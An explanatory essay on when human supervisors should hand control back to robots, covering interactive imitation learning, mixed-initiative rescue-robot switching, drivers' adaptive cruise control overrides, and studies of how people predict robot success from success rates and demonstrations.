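# Deciding when to hand control back to a robot: the problem of predicting what it will do

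## The decision to hand control back and the forecast it needs

People who supervise robots sometimes have to take control and then decide when to give it back. Suppose a robot arm is packing boxes and its gripper jams on a cardboard edge. The supervisor takes the controls, frees the gripper and lifts the arm clear. If the arm will now finish the box on its own, further manual work wastes time. If it will drive the gripper into the same edge again, it would be better for the supervisor to spend a few more seconds lining up the grasp by hand.

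A takeover switches control from the robot to the human supervisor, a hand-back returns control to the robot, and the period of human control in between is an intervention. Both changes of control are context switches, which take up the supervisor's time and attention. Deciding on a takeover mostly means noticing that something has gone wrong, but deciding on a hand-back requires a forecast. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) wrote in *LazyDAgger*, a paper about making these switches rarer, that knowing when to cede control "requires guessing how the robot will behave in the future".

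A robot that runs on a learned policy is harder to predict than a factory arm that repeats a programmed path. A policy is the rule that turns what the robot observes into its next action, and today it is usually a neural network trained on recordings of people doing the task. Nobody can tell from inspecting the network what the robot will do over the next ten seconds. The robot tends to do well in situations like the recorded ones and worse elsewhere. Its errors can compound, because a slightly wrong movement puts it in a slightly unfamiliar position, where the next movement is likely to be worse. Meeting situations unlike the training data is called distribution shift.

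Interactive imitation learning is a common remedy. A person watches the policy run, takes over when it goes wrong, and gives control back after fixing the problem. Engineers then add the person's corrections to the data and retrain the policy. Much of what researchers know about hand-backs comes from this kind of training because it involves so many of them.

In human-gated control, the person decides when control changes hands. In robot-gated control, the system decides, using a quantity that software can compute. This may be the action discrepancy (the distance between the robot's proposed action and the person's action in the same state), novelty (how unlike the training data the current state is) or risk (how likely the robot is to fail from here). *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) defines a separate test for each direction. The test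 for calling the person in uses the state and the robot's proposed action. The test for keeping the person in control also uses the person's action, which is available by then. The software therefore has more information at a hand-back than at a takeover, while the supervisor usually has less.

### Why a hand-back is harder to judge than a takeover

Before a takeover, the supervisor can watch the robot make mistakes. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people supervise a simulated arm on three tasks while it was learning. They also trained a reference policy for each task and used it to estimate, moment by moment, how close the arm was to success. People tended to take over after that estimate had levelled off or dropped for some time. The quality of the robot's action at the moment of takeover made almost no difference. A simple model based on stalled progress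 identified 61% of the moments of intervention in held-out data, but only 17.5% of the moments it flagged were actual interventions. Stalled progress is therefore a loose cue, but the supervisor can see it on the screen.

Some failures stay hidden for a while. Many current policies predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, all at once. Tang and Zhi (2026) point out in *AutoIntervene* that such a policy can keep moving the robot smoothly after a missed contact, when the task is no longer advancing. A supervisor who keeps watching will still notice that the object is not in the gripper.

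Before handing control back, a supervisor cannwatch the policy act, because the supervisor is the one moving the arm. The latest evidence about the policy is the failure that led to the takeover, and that happened in a different state. Teegavarapu and colleagues explain that human corrections often followed a different strategy from the one the policy eventually settled on because supervisors "do not observe the full policy". For example, a supervisor might grasp an object from the left where the policy would grasp from the right. Both strategies work, but a supervisor who sets the arm up to grasp from the left may be preparing it for a grasp the policy will not attempt.

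The supervisor also partly determines the state at a hand-back. While fixing the problem, a person may move objects or complete part of the task, and Tang and Zhi note that the robot then resumes at a different phase from the one where it stopped. The manual work does not always help. In the *Q-OIL* data, 30.1% of intervention segments left the arm further from the goal than before, measured by the number of steps the reference policy would still need.

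That last figure is not as bad as it looks, because moving away from the goal can be right. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained two-armed robots to hang shirts, seal containers and pack takeout boxes. They told operators to first bring the arms back to a position familiar from the original demonstrations, and only then complete the step that went wrong. Since people cannot tell by looking which positions are familiar to a policy, the team laid a heatmap over the camera picture, showing where the grippers had been during the demonstrations.

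Then they ended the episode instead of handing control back. In a simulated assembly task, this produced better policies than letting the robot carry on. They suggest this is because the states after an intervention come from a mixture of human and robot behaviour, and the policy would seldom reach such states by itself. The result concerns which data are worth training on. It does not measure how often a robot fails after a hand-back, though the same unfamiliar states would be a problem there too.

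A state that looks ordinary to a person can be unlike those the policy was trained on, because the person and the policy have different information. In the driving experiments in *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), the policy received seven numbers: the car's distance from the median, its heading and speed, the distances to the two edges of its lane, and the distance to the next obstacle in each of two lanes. A human driver sees the whole view through the windscreen, and uses much that the policy doesn't receive to judge that the car is back in a normal position.

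The policy may also have changed since the supervisor last watched it. Retraining is the point of interactive imitation learning, and it usually, but not always, improves the policy. In *BlenDAgger*, Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected corrections from fourteen novices and retrained policies on them. On one task, scooping almonds into a bag, the policies retrained on ordinary human-gated corrections fell to 0% full success, so a supervisor who expected them to behave like the earlier version would have been badly wrong.

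### What the forecast is worth

How good does the forecast have to be? Let p be the probability that the robot succeeds if the supervisor lets go now, and p′ the probability that it succeeds after a little more manual work. The extra work costs c and a failure costs F, both counted in seconds of the supervisor's time. Letting go now has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. Waiting has an expected cost of c + (1 − p′)F. Waiting is therefore the better choice when

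(p′ − p)F > c.

In an invented example, a failure loses 60 seconds, and 5 seconds of extra work before handing back would raise the chance of success from 0.80 to 0.95. Handing back now has an expected loss of 0.20 × 60 = 12 seconds. Doing the extra work first brings the expected total to 5 + 0.05 × 60 = 8 seconds, so the supervisor should wait.

Now suppose the supervisor overrates the robot and puts p at 0.90. The extra work then seems to save only 0.05 × 60 = 3 seconds, less than the 5 it takes, so the supervisor lets go at once and loses 4 seconds more on average than by waiting. A smaller overestimate would have done no harm, because with these figures the choice changes only when the supervisor's estimate of p passes about 0.87. Underrating the robot also wastes time. If p is really 0.90 and the supervisor believes it is 0.80, the supervisor waits and loses 8 seconds on average, instead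 of the 6 lost by letting go at once.

The rule depends on the difference between p′ and p, so a supervisor who overrates the robot by the same amount in both states will still choose correctly. The supervisor needs to know whether a few more seconds of help would make this robot more likely to succeed, which is more specific than knowing how reliable it is in general. The difference can be negative if the extra work moves the arm somewhere less familiar to the policy, and in that case waiting is never worthwhile.

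The time lost to a failure matters just as much. If a failure loses only 20 seconds, the supervisor in the example should let go immediately, because 5 more seconds of work would save only 4 seconds on average, even if it guaranteed success. If a failure loses 600 seconds because something breaks, the extra work is worthwhile once it raises the chance of success by one percentage point. People probably cannot judge a robot that finely by eye. It is also easy to underestimate both the time the extra work takes and the time a failure loses. Hoque and colleagues note that an intervention interrupts the supervisor's other work, adds a delay at each switch, and takes time for the correction itself. Handing control back too early means going through all of this again.

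The rule treats handing back control as a single decision, although a supervisor can keep postponing it. It also leaves out the value of the training data that a longer correction might provide.

### Leaving both switches to the person

HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) is the standard human-gated method. Its predecessor, DAgger, has an expert supply the correct action for the states that a learning policy visits. In the version that Kelly and colleagues compared against, a weighted coin toss at every time step decides whether the expert's action or the policy's goes to the machine. This is unpleasant for human experts because the steering wheel seems to respond late or not at all. They adapt their behaviour to that, and the recorded actions get worse.

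HG-DAgger gives the expert uninterrupted control instead. The policy drives until the expert sees it enter an unsafe situation. The expert then takes over, steers back to safety, and decides when to return control. Only the expert's actions during these interventions are added to the training set, and the policy is retrained on the whole set after each round of driving. In the road tests, a car had to weave between simulated parked cars on a two-lane road. The expert took over by turning the steering wheel and handed control back by pressing a button.

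The formal rule uses a "permitted set" of states that the expert considers safe. The expert drives outside the set and the policy drives inside it, so the same boundary determines both when the expert takes over and when the expert hands control back. The definition of the set leaves out the policy, even though the policy changes after every round and a state that is safe with one version may not be safe with the next. The expert's judgment that a state is safe still includes an implicit forecast of what the policy will do.

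A test by Kelly and colleagues shows how much the starting state matters. Their policy was an ensemble of networks trained for the same job, and they measured its "doubt" by the spread of the networks' outputs. They recorded the doubt at each human takeover and averaged the last quarter of those records to get a threshold. Then they started the trained policy in simulation from states above and below the threshold, all drawn from the same limited range of positions, headings and speeds. From low-doubt states, the car had about 0.6 collisions per kilometre and left the road 0.6 times per kilometre. From high-doubt states, those rates were 7.5 and 12, more than ten times higher, even though the states were similar. A driver about to press the button could not see the policy's doubt.

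The threshold came only from takeovers. The algorithm stores the doubt when the expert takes control but nothing when the expert gives it back, so it did not record whatever the drivers knew about when to hand control back.

Later systems also let the operator decide when to release control. One of them, *RoboCopilot* (Wu, Shentu and colleagues, 2025), pairs a two-armed mobile robot with two "leader" arms for the operator. While the policy is running, motors keep the leader arms in the same pose as the robot's, so the operator can grab them and take over at any moment without a jolt. On a task of carrying metal beams to a bin, a policy trained on 20 trajectories with human corrections succeeded 91.7% of the time, against 58.3% for one trained on 20 ordinary demonstrations. On a four-step kitchen task with 45 trajectories, the policy trained with corrections completed every step 30% of the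 time, against 0% for the one trained on ordinary demonstrations. People had to operate the robot for only about half of the steps in the corrected kitchen set. These scores are for finished policies working alone, so they show that the corrections were useful but not whether the operators released control at the right times.

The convention is still in use. In *Res-HIL* (2026), a method for training dexterous robot hands, the operator releases control "once the system has returned to a recoverable state". The operator must judge what counts as recoverable for that particular policy.

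There are good reasons to let a person decide when to switch control. People can use context that the policy never receives, such as a torn box or a colleague reaching into the workspace. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) adds that active human involvement keeps training safe and means engineers don't have to design a switching criterion for every task. This saves considerable work, because a robot-gated system needs thresholds, and according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), its effectiveness depends on the accuracy of the estimates behind them.

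Cai and colleagues also say that human gating requires the expert to monitor the whole of training, predict where the robot is heading and step in immediately. Kelly and colleagues concede in a footnote that their method does not suit settings where the expert cannot recognise danger and react quickly. Wu and colleagues list the need for a skilled operator as a limitation of their system. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues presented a related method, Expert Intervention Learning, in 2020. In a published review, one reviewer objected to its assumption that the expert takes over as soon as the robot leaves the region of good-enough behaviour. The reviewer wrote that people are inconsistent about where that region ends and cannot watch a robot attentively all the time.

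Most of this argument, on both sides, is about takeovers. The case for the human supervisor is strong there, because a wide view of the scene helps a person notice that a grasp has slipped. It is weaker for the hand-back, where the supervisor lacks knowledge about the policy that a better view of the box does not supply. Research has mostly had the same emphasis. When Teegavarapu and colleagues built a simulated supervisor from their human data, they gave it a rule for taking over when progress stalled, but no rule for handing control back. Instead, the program draws a duration at random from the shorter three quarters of the human interventions and returns control to the robot when that time is up.

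## Rescue-robot operators and drivers who decide for themselves

A learned policy is hard to predict partly because nobody wrote its rules. Automation with hand-written rules should be easier to predict. Researchers in Birmingham and Delft have studied how people share control with two such systems, a wheeled robot for searching damaged buildings and a car with cruise control.

In the Birmingham experiments, the operator drives the robot with a joypad and sees only a camera picture and a map. After clicking on a destination, the operator can press a button to let the robot drive there by itself, along the shortest route its planner finds. Pressing the button is a hand-back, and pressing it again is a takeover.

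In *Flexible Robotic Control via Co-operation*, Chiou (2017) had 24 people take a simulated robot through an 11 by 13.5 metre maze and back, with usable data from 23. The experiment made driving harder for the autonomous navigation in one part of the maze and for the human operator in another. Artificial noise in the laser scanner disrupted the autonomous navigation. The operator had to give a second task priority over driving, judging whether the two solid shapes on each of ten cards were identical or mirror images.

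Runs took 414 seconds on average when operators could switch between manual and autonomous driving, compared with 430 for fully manual runs and 484 for fully autonomous ones. Manual runs averaged 2.4 collisions, and runs with switching averaged 0.6. Operators therefore switched well enough to do better than either driver alone. The task made this easier because each handicap affected one driver, always in the same place, and the operators had practised with both.

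### Three reasons to switch

Operators changed mode 9.8 times per run on average, so they handed control back about five times. They let the robot drive 63% of the time, but individuals varied a great deal. One man switched 37 times because he briefly took over at almost every corner, where he felt the robot was driving badly.

Chiou's thesis reports no significant correlation between the number of switches and performance, and Chiou concluded that people often switched for other reasons. The evidence for this is a little weaker than it sounds, because people who switched more tended to finish sooner. The correlation between switches and driving time was −0.43, close to the −0.446 that Chiou counted as significant elsewhere in the same data.

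Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, attribute operators' switches to a preferred mode, the context, and a visible loss of performance. They compiled this list by watching the trials and analysing the records, and it doesn't include how many switches each factor explains.

An operator's preferred mode is the one they return to by instinct. Chiou links it to trust in the navigation software and to personality, since some people like to be in control and others are happy to supervise. Trust is a general kind of forecast. An operator who trusts the robot and hands back control after every corner is acting mostly from habit, without estimating how the robot will handle the next stretch.

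Context comes closest to a real forecast. In Chiou and colleagues' example, an operator notices noise in the sensor readings, expects the autonomous navigation to get worse, and takes over before it does. The operator is forecasting what the robot will do, but the forecast leads to taking control rather than handing it back. The thesis also describes operators who handed control to the robot because they expected the cards to appear. They were forecasting their own attention, and only had to believe that the robot would drive better than a person who was busy comparing shapes.

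An operator who switches modes after a visible loss of performance is reacting to it, as when the robot stops in front of an obstacle and the operator takes over. When the operator hands control back, the poor performance that prompts the switch is their own, and they may be the last to notice it. Chiou points out that an overloaded person can struggle to judge which mode is better, or even to press the button. This was the main argument for letting software switch modes as well.

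### A switcher that measures lost speed

The Birmingham team's switcher works alongside the operator. Either of them can change who is driving, an arrangement called mixed-initiative control. A second copy of the navigation planner runs all the time, using a map without any unexpected obstacles, and calculates how fast an undisturbed robot would be moving towards its goal. The raw error e is that speed minus the robot's actual speed. The switcher then smooths it to ignore brief hesitations:

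Eₜ = 0.06 eₜ + 0.94 Eₜ₋₁

The team chose the smoothing weight of 0.06 and a threshold of 0.07 metres per second by replaying the operators' earlier runs. They searched for the pair of values that would have produced switches closest in time to the operators' own, with a penalty for extra switches. The error cannot exceed 0.1 metres per second, so if the robot stops completely after driving with no error, the smoothed error passes the threshold after 20 readings.

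In a pilot test, this version switched far too often. The team replaced the single threshold with fuzzy logic, which sorts the error into overlapping grades of small, medium and large. The final version switches who is driving when the error is large, unless the robot is reversing, because a reversing robot is probably getting out of a corner.

The same rule applies in both directions, so a large error passes control to whichever of the person and the robot is not driving. The software doesn't estimate how well the new driver will do. Chiou and colleagues explicitly assume that whoever receives control can correct the problem. The switcher therefore hands control back to the robot based on a measurement of the person, without checking whether the robot can do better.

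For the simulated test, 16 of the original participants came back seven months later and drove the same maze twice. In one run both they and the switcher could change the driver, and in the other only the switcher could. An alarm, a synthetic voice and a message on the screen announced each automatic switch. The table compares these runs with the same people's earlier ones and includes results from a later test with a physical robot.

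| Test | Who could switch | Driving time (seconds) | Workload score | Switches per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Operator only | 418.5 | 43.6 | 10.4 |
| Simulated | Operator and switcher | 374.2 | 33.2 | 13.6 (1.3 by the switcher) |
| Simulated | Switcher only | 392.3 | 28.9 | 3.1 |
| Physical | Nobody (manual driving) | 366.3 | 38.9 | none |
| Physical | Operator only | 327.9 | 25.9 | 9.1 |
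| Physical | Operator and switcher | 349.5 | 29.9 | 15.1 (3.4 by the switcher) |

In simulation, shared switching was 44 seconds faster than operator-only switching. Operators also finished a set of cards in 34.5 seconds instead of 40, about as fast as people who had no robot to operate.

It is unclear how much the switcher contributed to this. It made only 1.3 switches per run, and none for four of the 16 people. Participants also knew the maze by then. Chiou and colleagues raise this problem, and answer that practice at switching cannot explain the good results of the switcher-only runs, where operators had no button for switching. But people could still have improved at driving and at comparing shapes. *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (Chiou, Talha and Stolkin, 2019) found signs of learning in both the navigation and the distracting task. In that study, shared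 and operator-only switching did equally well when navigation was the only task.

Some of the benefit may have been reassurance. Most participants said they trusted the switcher to keep the robot moving, and one remarked that even a neglected robot would "do something meaningful". The switcher-only runs used about three switches and were quicker than the runs the same people had managed with ten, which suggests that many of their own hand-backs had been unnecessary.

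### Conflicts for control

The physical test took place at weekends in a university building, across a corridor, two offices and an open area. Eight of the twelve volunteers had also been in the simulated test. They drove the robot to three search areas and looked in each for a hazard sign and a stuffed animal, which was either a meerkat, representing a living victim, or a teddy bear, representing a dead one. When they left an area, they had to mark on a paper floor plan where the victim and the hazard were, whether the victim was alive, what type of hazard it was, and which way the robot had gone. A box missing from the robot's map narrowed one office doorway, shiny surfaces interfered with the laser's readings, and the wireless signal was weak in one office.

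Each person did one run with each type of control, in varying order, so learning was less of a problem here. Operator-only switching was significantly faster than manual driving. Shared switching fell between the two and did not differ significantly from either. The team also found no significant difference in the time people spent on the floor plan or the mistakes they made on it.

Chiou and colleagues blame what they call conflict for control, in which the operator and the switcher keep overriding each other. They had told operators that the centre of each room was close enough, but some drove nearer to a hazard sign to read the letters. The robot was no longer moving towards its set destination, so the error grew and the switcher handed control to the autonomous navigation. The operator, who had not finished, took it back. The same thing happened to operators steering slowly past the box.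 The switcher paused for a couple of seconds after every switch, but the conflicts lasted longer.

The numbers fit this account. Shared control added 6.0 switches per run, close to the 6.8 it would have added if operators had immediately undone all 3.4 of the switcher's changes. Runs with more automatic switches also took longer (a correlation of 0.68), though the team notes that this may be because the switcher intervened more often for weaker drivers.

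In these bad hand-backs, the robot may well have driven competently towards a place where the operator no longer wanted to go. The chance of success in the decision rule has to mean success at what the operator now wants, and the switcher had no information about that. Operators who switched for themselves did not have this problem, and several participants found the automatic help redundant or intrusive.

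Later switchers from the same group mostly add information about the operator. *Human operator cognitive availability aware Mixed-Initiative control* (Petousakis, Chiou and colleagues, 2020) used computer vision to estimate whether the operator was free to attend to the robot. *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues, 2022) combined this with a guess at the operator's destination, based on the robot's heading and its distance from each possible goal. If the operator looks away while driving, the 2022 software hands control to the robot. If the operator is watching the screen and seems to be exploring something, it leaves the operator in charge even when the error is large.

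In a simulated test with 13 people, the experimenters counted 4.8 conflicts per run, down from 9.9 with the original switcher. The participants' own count fell by a similar amount. Total switches dropped from 28 to 16 and collisions from 1.2 to 0.2. That is a clear improvement, but there were still nearly five conflicts in a run of about four and a half minutes.

One design does predict how well the robot will perform. Ramesh, Braun and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Evaluation of Model Predictive Mixed-Initiative Variable Autonomy Systems*, divided the route into areas with noisy laser readings, uneven ground, both or neither. They had scores from earlier simulations for how well the robot coped with each condition under manual and under autonomous control. When the robot enters an area, the software looks up the scores for the next area and picks the mode with the higher score.

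Among the 14 participants with usable data, the version with the forecast caused fewer conflicts than the original switcher and gave people a better experience, although the runs were not significantly faster. The forecast works because the team had already measured the robot in those conditions and labelled each area by hand. The team left recognising conditions in an unfamiliar building to future work.

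Automatic switching may also have a drawback that doesn't show up in a count of conflicts. *Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment*, a comparison by another group, found that robot-gated switching made the task more efficient and less work for operators, but left them less aware of the situation. Human-gated switching had the opposite effects. Operators who have lost track of the scene are presumably less able to judge when to hand control back again.

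### Drivers who overrule the car soon after switching on

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a chosen speed and slows it when necessary to keep a chosen time gap to the car in front, while the driver still steers. In *Resuming manual control or not?*, Varotto, Farah and colleagues (2017) studied a version that works from a standstill up to 210 kilometres per hour. They had 23 BMW employees who had not helped to develop it each drive once along a motorway near Munich at peak hours. Six had never used such a system. After a stretch to try it out, all 23 drove 35.5 kilometres as they normally would.

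Drivers could take back control by braking or pressing a button, which switched the system off, or by pressing the gas pedal, which overruled it until they released the pedal. Varotto and colleagues divided the recordings into one-second steps and left out transitions close to lane changes. This gave them 23,568 seconds with the system on and a car ahead. Drivers switched the system off at the end of 55 of those seconds and overruled it at the end of 106.

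The team fitted a mixed logit model, which treats every second as a choice between leaving the system on, switching it off and overruling it. Each option has a score V, and the probability of choosing option j is

exp(Vⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Vₖ).

Leaving the system on has a score of zero. The score for each of the other two options is a weighted sum of factors such as speed, acceleration, nearby ramps, cars cutting in and the time since the driver switched the system on. It also includes a term for the driver's general tendency to intervene, and the model is called "mixed" because this tendency varies between drivers.

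Drivers were much more likely to overrule the system soon after activation. The logarithm of the time since activation has a weight of −0.74, so with everything else equal, the odds that a driver overrules the system rather than leaving it on are about six times higher after 5 seconds than after 60. The odds of switching it off rather than leaving it on are only about 1.6 times higher. In the raw data, 48.1% of the overrules came within 7 seconds of activation, and 76.1% came while the car was slowing down.

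This could mean that drivers often misjudge the hand-back, so the car does something they did not expect and they correct it. But the pattern could also come from how the car adjusts after the system is switched on. If the driver switches it on while close to the car in front, the car may slow down to open up the gap, and the driver may press the gas pedal because the slowing is annoying. Varotto and colleagues lean towards this second kind of explanation. They write that drivers press the pedal when the car accelerates less than they would like, and that this depends partly on how long the system has been active.

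The model gives some reason to think that settling does not fully explain the overrules. After accounting for the car's acceleration, it still finds that drivers are more likely to overrule the same amount of slowing just after switching on than a minute later. The gap to the car in front, which should matter if drivers are reacting to the car dropping back, had no significant effect. Surprise would explain the extra effect of recent activation, but so might a foot that is still near the pedal, or jerks too short to show up in one-second data. One driver accounted for 26 of the 106 overrules, so the raw percentages are a better description of pedal presses than of drivers.

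The claim that drivers misjudged the hand-back is an inference, because the instruments recorded what the car did but not what the drivers expected when they switched the system on. Some may have known that the car would slow down and planned to press the accelerator when it did. This would be sensible, because a driver can correct a wrong hand-back just by pressing the pedal, and the system then resumes by itself. A driver can therefore switch it on early without much confidence in what the car will do.

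Varotto, Farah and colleagues (2018) later proposed, in *Modelling decisions of control transitions and target speed regulations*, that drivers resume control or change the target speed when the risk they feel or the difficulty of the task falls outside the range they find acceptable. The limits of that range differ between drivers and change over time in the same driver. In this account, drivers take control more because of how the drive feels at that moment than because of a prediction of what the car will do.

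Neither explanation covers switching the system on. The 2017 model starts with it already active. In their review of earlier work, Varotto and colleagues describe some traffic simulators that do have a rule for switching on. In one from 1997, drivers turn on the cruise control when they are holding a fairly steady speed and have enough room to match the speed of the car in front by braking gently. That rule includes a small forecast of what the cruise control will have to do, but it is the same for every simulated driver.

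Real drivers were far less uniform. In the Munich study, the number of overrules per person ranged from 0 to 26, and the rescue-robot operators also differed widely in how long they let the robot drive. Personal preference explains some of this, but people can also understand a simple rule and still be unsure what the machine will do. A driver may know that the car brakes to restore a 1.8-second gap but not whether someone is about to cut in, and an operator may know that the robot takes the shortest route but not that its map is missing a box. Someone supervising a machine with a learned policy faces the same surprises and has no simple rule to reason from.

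## What people can predict from success rates and examples

When there is no simple rule for predicting what a robot will do, someone can still tell the supervisor how often it has succeeded and how it tends to fail. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines how people outside robotics interpret this information. A robot foundation model is a general-purpose policy that a user can ask to do tasks it has never tried. The study used 16 household tasks, including stacking cups, closing an oven door and moving a banana from a sink to a stove, taken from three published research projects. Success rates ranged from 20% to 100%, with a mean of about 66%.

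The team recruited 112 people online and excluded 11 who did not finish or kept failing a check that they had read the information. The other 101 saw all 16 tasks, each with a different combination of four kinds of information, from none to all four. They rated statements about the robot on a five-point scale, watched a video of it succeeding or failing, and answered more questions. The chance of seeing a success matched the robot's real success rate on that task.

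The table gives the four kinds of information, using the example of moving a bottle of tea to a refrigerator door.

| Information | Example | Felt better informed | More comfortable with the robot | Rated it useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated success rate | 1 success in 5 tries | Yes | If the rate was high | 79% |
| Estimated failure | Going for the wrong object | Yes, but less | No | 63% |
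| Success rate on a similar task | 4 successes in 5 tries with a soup can | Yes | If the rate was high | 84% |
| Failure on a similar task | Grasping the can, then halting | Yes, but less | No | 71% |

The "estimates" were the robot's measured results on the task, which the team presented as its own forecasts. Participants therefore had more accurate estimates than a robot could usually provide for an unfamiliar task.

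People felt better informed with each extra kind of information, but the amount of information explained only about 1% of the variation in their comfort. A high success rate mattered more, and higher rates also went with more confidence that the robot would succeed. When participants gave the highest confidence rating, the estimated success rate they had seen averaged only about 76%.

In a smaller study, 14 people watched a real robot arm put soup cans on a shelf in a university lobby. Most rated all four kinds of information useful, and the ratings did not differ significantly between kinds. Some asked what a failure would damage, which a success rate does not show. One worried about a can falling on a tiled floor.

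### Feeling informed and predicting correctly

Sheidlower and colleagues mainly measured how informed people felt. Participants never had to say outright whether the robot would succeed, so the team inferred their predictions from their confidence ratings, counting "agree" and "strongly agree" as predicting success and every other answer as predicting failure.

By this measure, only the estimated success rate made predictions more accurate. People who saw it were right 61.9% of the time, but they would have been right about 66% of the time if they had always predicted success, and about 76% if they had always chosen the outcome that the estimate showed was likelier. Their score was low partly because the measure counts a neutral answer as a prediction of failure.

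People rated the success rate on a similar task as the most useful information, but it did not improve their predictions, probably because the similar tasks were a bad guide. Three members of the laboratory had matched tasks by the skills they needed. They paired the tea bottle (20% success) with the soup can (80%), and wiping a board (100%) with pushing down a toaster lever (20%). Across the 16 tasks on the team's list, the success rate on the matched task was off by 30 percentage points on average. Guessing 66% for every task would have been off by only 19.

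Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, measured how well people could predict a program and, separately, how well they felt they could. The program was a simple one that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative. The researchers showed 200 people 20 of its decisions and asked them to predict its labels for new sentences. People felt better able to predict the program when a heatmap marked the important words than when a bar chart did, but their predictions were no more accurate. Adding random noise to the program made people's predictions much worse, but they felt just as able to make them. The correlation between feeling able to predict and predicting correctly was only 0.05, although there was a modest link in a statistical model that allowed for other factors.

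A text classifier differs greatly from a robot arm, but the finding suggests that a supervisor who says a briefing was helpful may still be unable to predict what the robot will do.

### Teaching people to predict a robot's path

Another option is to teach people the policy by example and test them on it. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) does this with simulated robots that move around a grid. The robot always takes the path with the best total score, and learners know what affects the score but not by how much. In one task, the robot loses 1 point for each step and m points for crossing mud. If it takes two extra steps to avoid the mud, m must be at least 2. If it drives through the mud when going round would take four extra steps, m is at most 4; the true value is 3.

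After a few demonstrations like these, learners draw the path they expect the robot to take on a new map. If they get it wrong, they see the correct path beside their own. In the full version of the loop, they also get another demonstration and more tests until they get one right. Lee and colleagues measured errors by "regret", the number of points by which a learner's path falls short of the robot's.

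In a study with 206 participants, average regret was 43% lower with the full loop (0.24) than with demonstrations alone (0.42). The median total number of demonstrations and tests was the same in both groups. Although the full-loop group became better at predicting the robot, the groups did not differ in how well they felt they understood it.

Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, tried to improve the tests with a technique from mathematics teaching, in which pupils find and correct mistakes in a worked answer. The study used the simpler loop of demonstrations, tests and feedback, and had three conditions:

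- The control group (14 people) drew the path they expected.
- The self-explanation group (13 people) drew the path and wrote down their reasons.
- The erroneous-example group (12 people) saw a wrong path, explained the mistake, and then drew and explained the correct path.

The wrong paths came from common mistakes in Lee and colleagues' data. Every participant learned about two robots, one that delivers packages and one that can pick up a skateboard to travel more efficiently. They then predicted the robots' paths on maps they had not seen, in one test straight afterwards and another 24 to 36 hours later. Thirty of the 39 participants came back for the second test.

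The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. The three groups did not differ significantly in correct paths or regret on either test, in how much they felt they had learned, or in how taxing they found it. Between the two tests, the average number of correct paths rose in both groups that wrote explanations and fell in the control group. Narayan takes this as a sign that explaining helps people remember a policy, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.59), and only eight people from the self-explanation group took the second test. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40.

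Fifteen of the 25 people who wrote explanations reasoned mostly about costs and rewards. One explained that fetching a green object would lengthen the route too much to be worth it. These 15 generally predicted better than people who copied earlier demonstrations or restated the goal, though those groups had at most four people each.

This kind of reasoning works because the grid robot weighs a few fixed costs. A neural-network policy has no such set of costs for a supervisor to learn. The grid robot also never fails, so learners predict only its route, not whether it will succeed. Knowing the route would still help when handing back control, for example by telling a supervisor which side the arm will grasp from. Tests like these could also show whether a supervisor has learned to predict the route, which a questionnaire about understanding would not.

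### One success rate, two opposite decisions

A published success rate usually describes runs from the start of a task, whereas a hand-back happens partway through. Suppose a robot grasps an object with probability g and, once it has the object, finishes the task with probability r. Its success rate for the whole task is

s = g × r.

Two robots with the same published success rate of 80% can fail at different points in a task. If one fails only at the grasp, its chance of success is 80% before the grasp and 100% once it has grasped the object. If the other always grasps the object but fails 20% of the time afterwards, its chance is 80% at both points.

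In Sheidlower and colleagues' study, the robot succeeded in four tries out of five at each of two tasks, lifting an orange out of a bowl and putting a soup can in a refrigerator. Its failure in the first task is described as not grasping the orange, and in the second as grasping the can and then halting.

Assume that each robot fails only in the way described, that a failure loses 60 seconds and that grasping the object by hand takes 5. With the orange, the supervisor should do the grasp and then let go, because this saves 0.20 × 60 = 12 seconds on average for 5 seconds of work. With the can, grasping by hand gains nothing, so the supervisor should let the robot do it. A supervisor who is already holding the can should carry on by hand if putting it in the refrigerator takes less than 12 seconds.

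Eleven of the 16 tasks had only five tries each, which is too few to establish any of this for the real robots. Four successes in five tries are compatible with a true success rate from about 38% to 96%, and a single failure cannot show that a robot always fails at the same point.

*PACE-Bench* (Ta and Le, 2026) has much more data, from 380 simulated runs with each of three policies. One of the policies, OpenVLA, was also in Sheidlower and colleagues' study. The simulator records where everything is, so software can check whether the robot got near the object, touched it, grasped it and reached the goal.

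| Success rate | OpenVLA | UniVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task | 71.1% | 90.8% | 97.4% |
| Getting near the object | 93.6% | 99.3% | 99.5% |
| Touching it, once near | 93.2% | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| Grasping it soon after touching it | 84.7% | 91.0% | 94.0% |
| Reaching the goal, after any grasp | 88.9% | 94.6% | 98.5% |

OpenVLA's chance of success rises from about 71% at the start to about 89% once it has grasped the object. The comparison is approximate because the table's lower rows count objects, and some tasks involve two. For π0.5, grasping the object hardly changes the chance of success. Of OpenVLA's 110 failed runs, 56 failed at or before the grasp, 38 failed after it, and the software could not classify the other 16. A supervisor who takes over the grasp from OpenVLA therefore prevents about half of its failures, but should keep watching when it puts the object down.

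In these runs, the robot had made the grasp itself. After a person's grasp, the arm may be in a state less familiar to the policy, so 89% could be too high. In *RoboRecover*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) started policies in the middle of simulated runs that had gone wrong. A policy called UnifoLM succeeded 98.83% of the time from the normal start but only 48.00% from these disturbed states. π0.5 succeeded less often from the normal start (94.17%) but more often from the disturbed states (64.40%), so anyone choosing between them by the usual rate would have picked the policy that recovers less well.

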